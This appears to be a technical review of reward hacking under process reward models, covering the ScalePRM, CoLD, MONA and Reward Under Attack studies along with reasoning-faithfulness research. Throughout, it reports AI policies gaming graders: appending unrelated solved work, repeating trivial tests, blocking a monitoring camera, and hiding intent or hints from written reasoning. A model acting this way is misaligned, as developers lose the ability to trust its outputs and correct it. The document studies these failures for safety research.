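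In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define a PRM as any function that divides an attempt into parts and gives each part a reward. Under this definition, an outcome reward is the special case with one part, so a policy that writes its whole attempt as one step turns the step-level reward back into an outcome reward.

*ScalePRM* discourages both too many steps and too few with a penalty tied to the number of steps. Setting this penalty requires some idea of how many steps a solution should have, which varies by problem. A more thorough remedy is to stop the policy from deciding where steps begin and end. Sullivan and Koller show how this can work when the policy makes several attempts at the same problem. Any opening that several attempts share word for word counts as a step, and a new step begins where they diverge. The reward for a step is the average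 outcome of the attempts that contain it. If three attempts begin with the same sentence and two of them reach the right answer, the sentence gets 2/3.

Under this scheme, a policy gains nothing by inserting a marker or a line break. However, Sullivan and Koller prove that ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training on these step rewards if each batch gets one update and every token has equal weight. Like Monte Carlo labels, these step rewards therefore add no information beyond the outcomes.

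### Solving a different problem

In the most damaging exploit in *ScalePRM*, which did not involve counting steps, the policy followed a wrong answer with correct but unrelated work. In one problem, it had to calculate how many minutes Aya takes to walk nine kilometres at a certain speed and stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the PRM gave the whole text a reward of 1.

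When the reward was only the PRM's verdict, with no conditions on the format, policies trained on PRMs with or without written rationales earned the maximum reward within 50 to 100 updates. Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems and on AIME, an American high-school competition, fell almost to zero.

A learned outcome grader failed in the same way after about 400 updates, so step grading didn't create this weakness. The policies did exploit it sooner under the step graders. An exact check that accepts a single answer would have rejected 2.5. The researchers stopped the exploit by giving no reward unless a solution had exactly one answer section, one boxed answer and nothing after it. A program can easily check these conditions, but someone has to see the exploit before writing the rule.

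Outcome rewards also have causal failures when there is no answer key. In another run, the researchers treated the most common answer among sixteen attempts as the right one. Agreement between attempts is normally a sign that they are right, and at first this reward worked about as well as one based on the true answers. After 150 updates the run collapsed because the policy had learned to produce agreement directly by giving the same wrong answer every time, much as the other policies produced extra steps.

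### Better results without counting steps

The format conditions were in place when the policy trained on the rationale-writing PRM beat the one trained on exact answer checks, by 47.4 per cent to 43.9 with one attempt per problem. The researchers also averaged sixteen attempts per problem, which removes much of the luck in single attempts. Taking the mean of those results over the six benchmarks gives:

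| Training reward | Mean accuracy over sixteen attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| PRM with rationales | 45.2 |
| Exact answer check | 41.4 |
| PRM without rationales | 40.3 |

The policy trained on the PRM with rationales beats the one trained on the exact check on all six benchmarks. A control policy trained on coin flips did not improve in accuracy. These results are good evidence against the strongest form of the relocation objection, which holds that every failure an outcome reward allows reappears in the text. If that were true, a policy trained on a grader of that text should not solve more new problems than one trained on true answers.

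But the best-performing reward uses the step verdicts only indirectly. The PRM checks each step before giving a final verdict, which becomes the policy's single reward for the whole solution. Splitting or merging steps can raise the reward only if it changes that verdict. The formula that rewarded correct steps separately performed worst, which suggests that step grading is more useful for reaching a final verdict than for assigning rewards to individual steps.

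The gain from cancelling misaligned reward signals showed that step verdicts can still help more directly when a safeguard limits the number of steps. These results all measure final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning in correct solutions became sounder.

### Longer steps and higher scores

Besides moving boundaries, a policy can make each step longer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by repeating text or having the model DeepSeek-V3 reword them at greater length. The mathematics stayed the same, but the longer versions scored higher. The researchers describe two causal paths from a step to its score, one through correctness and one through length, and try to remove the second.

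To do so, they train the PRM together with a second model, the bias estimator. The estimator receives a blurred version of each step, so that it picks up surface features more easily than the mathematics. The training loss punishes any correlation between the PRM's score and the length of a step, and rewards such a correlation in the estimator. The corrected score is

r* = r · s − c · s − αℓ

where r is the PRM's score, s is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length, and c and α are constants.

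The algebra doesn't clearly support Zheng and colleagues' description of this as subtracting the part of the score that comes from length. The formula can be rewritten as s(r − c) − αℓ, so a larger s lowers the score when r is below c and raises it when r is above c. The loss also doesn't determine whether s rises or falls as steps get longer, because it rewards correlation in either direction. The case for the method therefore depends more on its results than on the causal derivation.

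When the PRM chose among sixteen solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised accuracy on MATH problems from 44.8 to 49.2 per cent, and the chosen solutions were 44 per cent shorter. Averaged over two test sets, accuracy rose by 3.6 points for Llama and by about 1.1 points for each of two smaller models. A plain length penalty made the chosen solutions 11 per cent shorter but left accuracy on MATH at 44.8 per cent, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

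Zheng and colleagues also used the corrected PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. This policy solved more problems, with shorter solutions, than one trained on the uncorrected PRM. A developer can therefore reduce a causal failure once she knows which feature is responsible. The correction doesn't target features she hasn't identified, and it may discard some real information, since very short steps often leave out part of the reasoning.

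### How much of the reward was style

*Reward Under Attack* measures how much a policy can gain from phrasing. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024. The only reward was the score from a Skywork PRM of the same size. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems never went above 4 per cent, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

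To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers gave it problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean PRM score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing lowered it by 0.169, or 43 per cent of the gain. If the policy had only learned to reason better, rephrasing should have made almost no difference. This applies the wording test for a causal failure to a policy that training has moved towards the wording its grader favours.

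The other 57 per cent of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing keeps a solution's claims and structure, including any impressive but irrelevant equation. The researchers describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and the accuracy on the training problems supports this description. The 43 per cent therefore measures how much of the gain depended on wording, and the total share of undeserved reward could be much larger.

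However, the experiment lacks a control that could lower the figure. The researchers don't report how rephrasing the original policy's solutions changes their scores under the same PRM. If rephrasing lowers any solution's score by 0.05, for example because the new text is less like the PRM's training data, then only 0.119 of the loss, equal to 30 per cent of the gain, reflects a learned style.

### Why ordinary rewording had shown almost nothing

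Before training any policy, the same researchers had tested PRMs for style bias and found hardly any. They had GPT-4o rephrase, lengthen or shorten ordinary solutions, and checked that the mathematics stayed the same. On average, rephrasing lowered scores by 0.02 with a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and by 0.01 with a Qwen PRM, while lengthening lowered them by 0.03 and 0.01. The researchers took this as a sign that PRMs had largely overcome the biases known from outcome graders.

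The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o chose its rewordings without regard to their scores, whereas training favors rewordings that raise the score. Some of GPT-4o's rewordings raised the score and others lowered it, and the average change was near zero.

With the Skywork PRM, the effect of rephrasing had a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose the possible rewordings of a single solution vary by the same amount and follow a normal distribution. A random rewording then lowers the score by 0.02 on average, but the best of 100 raises it by about 0.11 and the best of 1,000 by about 0.14. A grader can therefore pass a test of average style bias and still substantially reward a policy for finding a high-scoring style. A more informative test would measure how much the best of many rewordings raises the score.

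The grader's size may also matter, since the tests on ordinary solutions used PRMs with 7 billion parameters, while the rephrasing result comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Differences in graders and rewriting methods may also explain why Zheng and colleagues found that longer steps scored higher. Unlike GPT-4o's rewordings, their rewriting included plain repetition.

The 43 per cent result is strong evidence that a policy can exploit style, but the exact share is unlikely to hold for other policies and graders. The policy was small and could solve almost none of its training problems, so better phrasing may have been the only way it could earn more reward. A stronger policy could have gained from better reasoning too. The result also comes from one PRM and a few dozen problems, in a March 2026 preprint that other groups have not yet replicated.

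The paper's tests of logical errors are harder to use because its text and table conflict. In one test, the researchers paired each solution with an unrelated question. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised the mismatch, with most score changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly missed it. But the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen (−0.32) than for Skywork (−0.20).

The researchers also trained a policy on the Qwen PRM. Within 100 updates, it earned the maximum reward by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and its accuracy fell to zero. This is an extremal failure, like the empty replies in PURE. The policy earned the reward by leaving out the solution, so another harmless opening would probably have earned the same reward.

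### Consistent text without the question

The Qwen and Skywork PRMs react to contradictions as well as to style. *Reward Under Attack* reports a test in which the numbers in a question were changed but the solution was not. The average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen PRM and 0.45 with the Skywork PRM, although the solution was as fluent as before. These results suggest that the paper goes too far in concluding that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning.

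Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, offer an explanation that fits this better. They argue that graders mainly check whether a text is consistent with itself. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or cut some of the steps, and then had the grader choose the best of several solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when the grader chose from eight solutions. The Skywork PRM graded solutions from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the two Llama graders graded solutions from a weaker Llama model with 1 billion.

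| Grader | Single attempt | Full text | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama outcome grader | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The graders chose no better than chance when given a wrong question, but kept between 60 and 80 per cent of the benefit of choosing when given no question at all. Xu and colleagues call the effect of removing the question minor, which slightly understates it for the Llama graders. The Skywork PRM, however, scored 67.2 per cent without the question and 67.4 per cent with it when choosing among sixteen solutions.

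Solutions often restate the question, so a grader that does well without being given the question may be recovering much of it from the text. Still, the results show that the grader can work mostly from text the policy wrote. A coherent solution normally comes from working through the problem, but a policy could learn to write coherent solutions to a different problem. Training might exploit this weakness, but Xu and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they didn't observe that happening.

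The Llama outcome grader shows the same pattern as the Llama PRM, which suggests that step labels neither cause nor fix this weakness. Replacing a learned outcome grader with a step grader leaves the weakness in place, while replacing an exact answer check with a step grader introduces it.

Solution appending may be an example of training exploiting this preference for consistency. When Xu and colleagues swapped the question, the solution contradicted it and the graders' choices got worse. In *ScalePRM*, the policy avoided the contradiction by supplying its own question. It added a matrix problem and a correct solution after Aya's walk, and the PRM gave full marks even though the matrix problem was not in the prompt.

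## Causal failures across steps: early actions that distort later grades

In the exploit with Aya's walk, text that the policy had already written changed what the PRM's later grades measured. Actions outside the text can do the same. A policy that writes the tests for its own program can make them easy to pass, and an agent in a simulated room can push a box in front of the camera that monitors it. Even if the grader follows the same rule as before, high grades no longer depend on good work.

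A step grader could in principle stop this by marking down the early action when it happens. Whether that is enough depends on how training uses the later grades.

### Two routes through a two-step task

Suppose a grader scores each step of a two-step task. A policy that does the task honestly scores 1 on each step. If it instead uses part of the first step to tamper with the grader's sensor, its first score drops to 0.8, but it then scores 3 on the second step for work that deserves 0.

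Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with its own score plus all the scores that follow. The honest route then totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the tampering route 0.8 + 3 = 3.8, so training favours tampering even though the grader scored the honest first step higher. To reverse this, the grader would have to score the tampering step below −1. Many training methods shrink the next score by a factor γ, but tampering still has the higher total whenever 0.8 + 3γ is greater than 1 + γ, which holds for any γ above 0.1. In practice γ is usually close to 1.

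If training credits the first step only with its own score, the honest first step scores higher, 1 to 0.8. But this depends on how that score is produced. Suppose the developer estimates it by sampling several continuations from the first step and averaging their second-step scores.

| What training uses to credit the first step | Honest | Tampering | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score plus the next score | 2 | 3.8 | Tampering |
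| Its own score | 1 | 0.8 | Honesty |
| The next score, averaged over continuations | 1 | 3 | Tampering |

In the last row, only the first step is graded and no grades are added together, yet tampering gets the higher grade because the grade now includes the later score. Even if the grade is 90 per cent immediate score and only 10 per cent estimated later score, tampering still comes out ahead, by 1.02 to 1.

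Under PURE's minimum rule, the honest route scores higher here, 1 to 0.8, but only because it has no weak step. If honest work scored 0.7 at the second step, tampering would score higher under this rule too.

### Short-sighted training with a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking, or behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In single-step hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step hacking, an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high total, and neither is sufficient alone. The tampering route is a multi-step hack because blocking the sensor earns nothing until the policy exploits the blockage. A step here ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its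 environment, so it can be much longer than a line of reasoning.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The two objectives for an action at step i are:

ordinary training: r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …

MONA: r_i + A_i

Here r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the approval, a forecast by an overseer (a person or a model) of how much the action will help later. Without the approval, a policy would have little reason to do preparatory work whose benefits come only later. The approval lets the policy learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

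In the two-step example, suppose the overseer doesn't understand what the tampering is for and expects a later score of 1 on either route. The honest step then gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the tampering step gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The honest step scores higher as long as she expects tampering to add less than 0.2 to the later score, even if she doesn't recognise the tampering as harmful.

Farquhar and colleagues state the advantage as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and look for paths that lead from the action through the quantity to a reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Under ordinary training there is such a path to every later reward r_j:

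action → state i → state i+1 → … → state j → r_j

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are not part of the objective for this action, and the only paths are

action → state i → r_i

action → state i → A_i

The agent has a control incentive on the state it immediately produces, on the immediate reward and on the approval, but on nothing later.

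The proof is short because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's usefulness depends mainly on whether the diagram fits a real training run. The diagram assumes that nothing after the action influences the approval. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a model may still set up a hack because of habits or aims it got elsewhere. The model also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action sound promising to a human rater.

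### Ten copies of an easy test

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on a two-step programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a problem and writes ten tests. A fixed language model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover, and this grade is the first reward. Gemini then writes the program. The second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The first reward has a tenth of the weight of the second. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

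Both methods used the same rewards. Under ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it, while MONA reinforced each step only with its own reward.

After 300 to 400 updates, both policies wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. When the problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary policy tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA policy also tested phrases and single letters. After about 500 updates, the ordinary policy was clearly hacking the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary policy settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant.

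The ordinary policy earned more training reward than the MONA policy but did worse on held-out tests. All ten copies of the easy test were valid and correct, so the step grader had no basis for giving them a lower score. The easy test also let the wrong program earn 0.016 more reward than the right one, because returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it.

This is strong evidence that grading the first step isn't enough, because the grades were the same in both conditions and only the link to the later reward differed. It is weaker evidence that MONA teaches a policy to write good tests, because MONA's reward for the tests doesn't favour broad coverage either, and an easy test may even be easier to write correctly. The MONA policy probably kept writing varied tests because it already had some tendency to, and its reward did little to discourage this.

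Another approach is to improve the reward for the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test whenever correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests. Its reward also depends on how well a test separates correct programs from incorrect ones, judged with the help of known good tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes "self-collusion", in which a single model that writes both programs and tests, and can see the programs, writes trivial tests for easy reward. It instead trains two models with opposing aims, so that the test writer earns more for valid tests that expose defects. Both methods target easy tests, so they require someone to notice that problem first, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has noticed.

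### Two boxes and a camera

The second environment, Camera Dropbox, has longer sequences of actions. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and the agent has at most 50 moves. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score with both boxes. The second box adds 1 point and 50 moves subtract only 0.5, so tampering always earns more in total if the agent can finish in time.

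Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from the expected reward, at each position, of a policy that delivers one box as intended. They sometimes added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. They varied the horizon, the number of moves over which the agent optimises reward, from one move (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary training).

With an accurate forecast, the one-move agent delivered a single box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With a noisy forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without tampering. In a modified version where blocking the camera took several boxes, longer horizons were safe. A developer who knew how many moves the shortest hack took could choose a horizon accordingly, but for an unknown hack she would have to guess.

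The researchers also trained neural networks on the original task, averaging ten trials per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the researchers' released results. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

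To test whether MONA avoided the hack only because the agent never tried it, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour and produced the intended one in about as many updates as it took from scratch. The short horizon therefore changes which behaviour training reinforces, as the theorem predicts, rather than just limiting exploration. But the forecast came from a policy that already did the task properly, which a developer with a hard new task wouldn't have.

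*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists rewards for individual tool calls and MONA as separate remedies for agents that exploit their graders. The two experiments show why these remedies should be kept separate. Grading more steps gives the grader more chances to notice a bad action, but a policy can still gain reward by distorting later grades if training credits those grades to earlier actions. Removing that credit, rather than adding grades, reduces this kind of causal failure.

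### When the forecast depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also restored the link on purpose. They used a third environment, in which a policy summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The policy isn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but doing so would raise its reward. Ordinary training led the policy to use nationality, but MONA did not.

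The researchers then changed how MONA's approval worked. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The policy's own later rewards still played no part in training the first step, so it had no incentive to write summaries that set up its own later decisions. But it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to the profitable decision. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too.

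The theorem explains this result. Approval based on what happens next adds an arrow from later states to A_i, and with it a new path:

action → state i → state i+1 → A_i

The incentive to control the later state is back, even though training still looks only one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer imagines how she would finish the task herself and approves of actions that would help her. She can also judge how useful an action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what it actually does. Their main experiments use this type of approval. Approval depends more on outcomes when she or the agent completes the task in a simulator and she uses the result. It depends on them most when she waits for the real rewards and adds them up, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

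A prediction market, where traders bet on the result, falls between these. Traders can make good forecasts without observing the outcome, but they may notice a hack and, without telling the overseer, bet that it will earn a high reward. So an accurate forecast can be dangerous if it predicts the reward instead of the goal. In the two-step example, a perfect forecast of the later score is 1 for honesty and 3 for tampering, so MONA would choose tampering.

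This also limits another of the paper's theorems. If the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. But that policy is optimal for the reward as written, so if the reward has a loophole, the policy uses it. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this by calculating the approval from a reward that penalised the second box.

### Monte Carlo labels and answer checks

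Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on observed consequences, and they name *Math-Shepherd* among the methods this excludes. Its Monte Carlo labels are noisy, and they can also reward an early step for corrupting the test of success. Sampling more completions would not prevent that corruption from being rewarded.

Suppose a developer uses Monte Carlo labels to grade the tests in the programming task. After a varied set of tests, 45 per cent of the completer's programs are correct and 50 per cent pass the tests. After ten copies of an easy test, 40 per cent of the programs are correct and 100 per cent pass.

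| What counts as success | Label for varied tests | Label for ten easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the policy's own tests | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Passing reliable hidden tests | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Labels based on the policy's own tests restore the link between early actions and later grades, and they reward the hack. With hidden tests that the policy can't change, an early step can raise its label only by making correct programs more likely.

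The same holds in mathematics when a program compares the final answer with a stored key. No sentence in the solution changes the key, so summing future rewards doesn't encourage the policy to tamper with it. Monte Carlo labels can still reward unsound reasoning that leads to the right answer, as in the face-mask problem, but that failure doesn't involve altering the check. The protection is lost if an agent can edit the file that stores the key, or if agreement among the policy's own attempts replaces the key.

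Many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo labels before the policy's training starts and then stay fixed, so the outcome of the current attempt can't directly affect the grade. But if the labelled data included successful tampering, the PRM may have learned to reward such steps because they led to high scores. If the data included none, the PRM is like an overseer who doesn't know what the tampering is for. Continuing to update a PRM from new outcomes, as PRIME does, would add newly discovered hacks to its training data unless the outcome check rejects them.

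Whether step-level rewards reduce the failure therefore depends on the check they replace or supplement. If early actions can't alter the outcome check, there is no such failure to reduce, and adding step scores that they can alter can create one. If early actions can alter the outcome check, summed step scores can leave the failure in place, as they did with the easy tests. Short-sighted training on scores that don't depend on outcomes can reduce it.

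### Lost performance and single-step hacks

Cutting the link also keeps the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, because a human overseer would not have approved of it in advance. Losing the move would have had no safety benefit in Go, since the rules define winning exactly and there is no faulty reward to exploit.

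A similar loss could occur in ordinary projects. An agent that has spent weeks on an aircraft design may have a good reason to ask a supplier about one bolt. An overseer who hasn't followed the work can't easily tell that question from many others that sound equally sensible, so her approval gives the agent little guidance. She can study the project in more depth, but grading then takes longer.

MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from the next state, the policy earns at least as much as the expert. Ordinary training will usually earn more reward than either, and the extra reward may come from better plans or from hacks. In 2025 the researchers didn't recommend MONA for systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

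MONA doesn't discourage hacking that takes place within a single step. In the programming task, the policy could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. It could do this entirely in the second step, where the reward for passing tests is immediate. The trailer-editing policy that overspent its budget is a related case, since its turn scores were never credited to earlier turns.

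A hack that takes several steps can also begin with an action that looks good on its own. If the tampering step in the two-step example scored 1.1 instead of 0.8, short-sighted training would choose it without considering the second step. Once the sensor is blocked, the second step earns its score of 3 immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such accidents, but consider them much less dangerous than a search for hacks. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

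The developer can limit single-step hacks by making steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the largest step she can still evaluate accurately. Shorter steps limit the damage each action can do, but the overseer's forecasts matter more because more of the task lies beyond each step.

### Learning the forecast

In practice, a model would probably have to provide most of the approval. Heath tested this on Camera Dropbox in a March 2026 preprint. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent in the original MONA results.

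The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Heath says longer training could improve performance or bring the hacking back. His comparison of ordinary training with MONA isn't a full replication, because it uses figures from the original researchers' released results.

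The classifiers also had information that MONA is supposed to work without. One was trained to predict hacking, which required someone to already know what the hack looked like. A harder test would be to train the forecaster on data in which nobody had identified the hack, and then train the agent long enough to become good at the task.

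## Adversarial failures: reasoning written to satisfy the grader

A policy may write reasoning that gets high scores from a step grader out of habit, because training reinforced that kind of text, or as a strategy, because it uses its knowledge of the grader to pursue a goal of its own. Both can produce the same text and training score, but they respond differently when the grading changes. A habit lasts until training on the new scores gradually removes it, while a strategy can change as soon as the policy learns about the new grader.

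Manheim and Garrabrant classify the habit as a cobra effect and the strategy as adversarial misalignment, both of which are adversarial failures. A misaligned agent does its damage through the other types of failure, so a strategic policy doesn't need a new weakness in the grader. It could use the padding and phrasing that arise by accident in training, but only when they help.

### Habit or strategy

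The published failures of step graders mostly show learned habits rather than deliberate strategies. In *ScalePRM* a policy appended a solved matrix problem to a wrong answer, in *PURE* one replied "Thank you.", and in *Reward Under Attack* one learned a style that the PRM overrated. Trial and error with reinforcement is enough to explain all three. A policy trying to game a mathematics grader unnoticed would also be unlikely to give an answer as conspicuous as "Happy Birthday." These experiments didn't change what the policy believed about its grader, so they can't rule out a deliberate strategy, but they give no evidence of one.

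Behaviour that looks planned can be a learned habit. Gemini's ten copies of an easy test helped only once it wrote a program to pass them, which looks like planning, but ordinary reinforcement learning could produce that sequence through many small updates without the model planning it.

A developer can test whether a policy is acting strategically by changing its beliefs about the grader without giving it new rewards. If the policy's behaviour changes immediately, habit is a poor explanation for it.

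Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence that models act on such beliefs. Besides the o3 versions, they tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the gap in coding style between copies with opposite beliefs grew from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. The other model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

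To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the party each copy was trained to flatter. During o3's training, the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew, while the effect of the other parties' preferences stayed near zero when the grader was not involved. A general increase in obedience would not produce this pattern.

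These results suggest that a policy earning reward by exploiting one grader after another may go beyond habit and learn to find out what each grader rewards. In one example, a model late in training was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A habit of writing particular phrases can't explain that answer, though the model may have mistaken the stray data for an instruction.

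These tests didn't involve step graders, so the evidence that a policy would deliberately write its reasoning to satisfy one is indirect. The evidence that it would do so to protect another goal, rather than just for approval, is even weaker.

### Making the policy write its plan down

Step grading can reduce strategic gaming if the policy can't carry out its plan without writing it down. Suppose passing the outcome check earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes half the time, and a hack always passes. With the outcome reward alone, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and the hack earns 1.

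Now suppose the policy has to write k steps that belong only to the hack. A step grader recognises each of them with probability d, independently, and gives the whole attempt 0 if it recognises any. The hack then earns

(1 − d)^k

| Hack steps the policy must write | Hack's reward, d = 0.3 | Hack's reward, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
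| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

With d = 0.3, the grader misses 70 per cent of suspicious steps, but an honest attempt still earns a higher average reward than a hack that takes two or more of them. False alarms don't change this much. If the grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest steps, a five-step honest attempt earns 0.39 on average, compared with 0.17 for a five-step hack at d = 0.3. With d = 0.1, the honest attempt earns more only when the hack takes at least seven steps.

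The result depends on the task and on how capable the grader is relative to the policy. If the policy can work out the hack without writing anything, k is 0 and the step grader adds nothing. If the policy is much more capable than the grader in the domain, d may be close to 0 because the grader can't identify what the steps are for. The grader's misses may also not be independent. A grader that can't recognise this kind of hack will miss all ten steps, and adding more steps won't help.

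Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing bad intent in its reasoning text can lead it to hide the intent while continuing the behaviour.

### When the steps don't report the computation

The failure may also move to a mismatch between the written steps and the computation that determines the answer. For example, a policy might find the answer to a math problem in a file, copy it and then write a correct derivation. The outcome reward is 1 and every step deserves a high score, but the policy didn't get the answer from the derivation.

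When a model takes an answer from a file and then writes a proof to reach it, the harm in mathematics is limited, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model got the answer. If the answer were wrong, the model would have to write an invalid step to reach it, and a good step grader could find that step. The harm is greater when a developer uses the text to learn why a model acted. A model that decides on a loan partly by nationality can write an accurate paragraph only about the applicant's income, and a grader checking that paragraph would find no errors.

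Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

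The same study trained a model in six environments where hints pointed to wrong answers and choosing those answers earned the reward. The model learned to use the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

No grader read the reasoning during that training, so unfaithful steps can develop under outcome rewards alone. That is a reason not to blame step-level rewards for them by default. The study had no comparison model trained on step scores, so we can't tell whether step scores would have made the reasoning more or less faithful. A model can also follow a hint without writing out any work, so the hint is easy to leave out of the reasoning.

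A 2026 study from OpenAI and several universities, by Korbak, Carroll, Baker and their co-authors, tested whether models can reshape their reasoning on request. The models solved problems while following an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding a certain word. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models, tested on more than 13,000 tasks, followed the instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher top score, 36.1 per cent, but puts most models below 10 per cent. It also reports that models had less control on harder tasks and in longer reasoning. This fits the idea that a policy has less freedom over its text when it needs the text to solve the problem.

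Low scores on this test are only partly reassuring about step-level rewards. The test measures how well a model can control its reasoning when asked, but training can change the reasoning without the model controlling it. Korbak and colleagues also caution that direct optimisation pressure could make reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, even if models have little control over it. A step-level reward on the reasoning applies this kind of pressure.

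### Training the grader against an opponent

One reply to all this is to make the grader harder to fool. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM against a second model, the generator. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to turn it into a wrong step that the PRM will accept. A program decides whether the new step is really wrong by comparing its numbers, nouns and order of operations with the reference. The rewards are:

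| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

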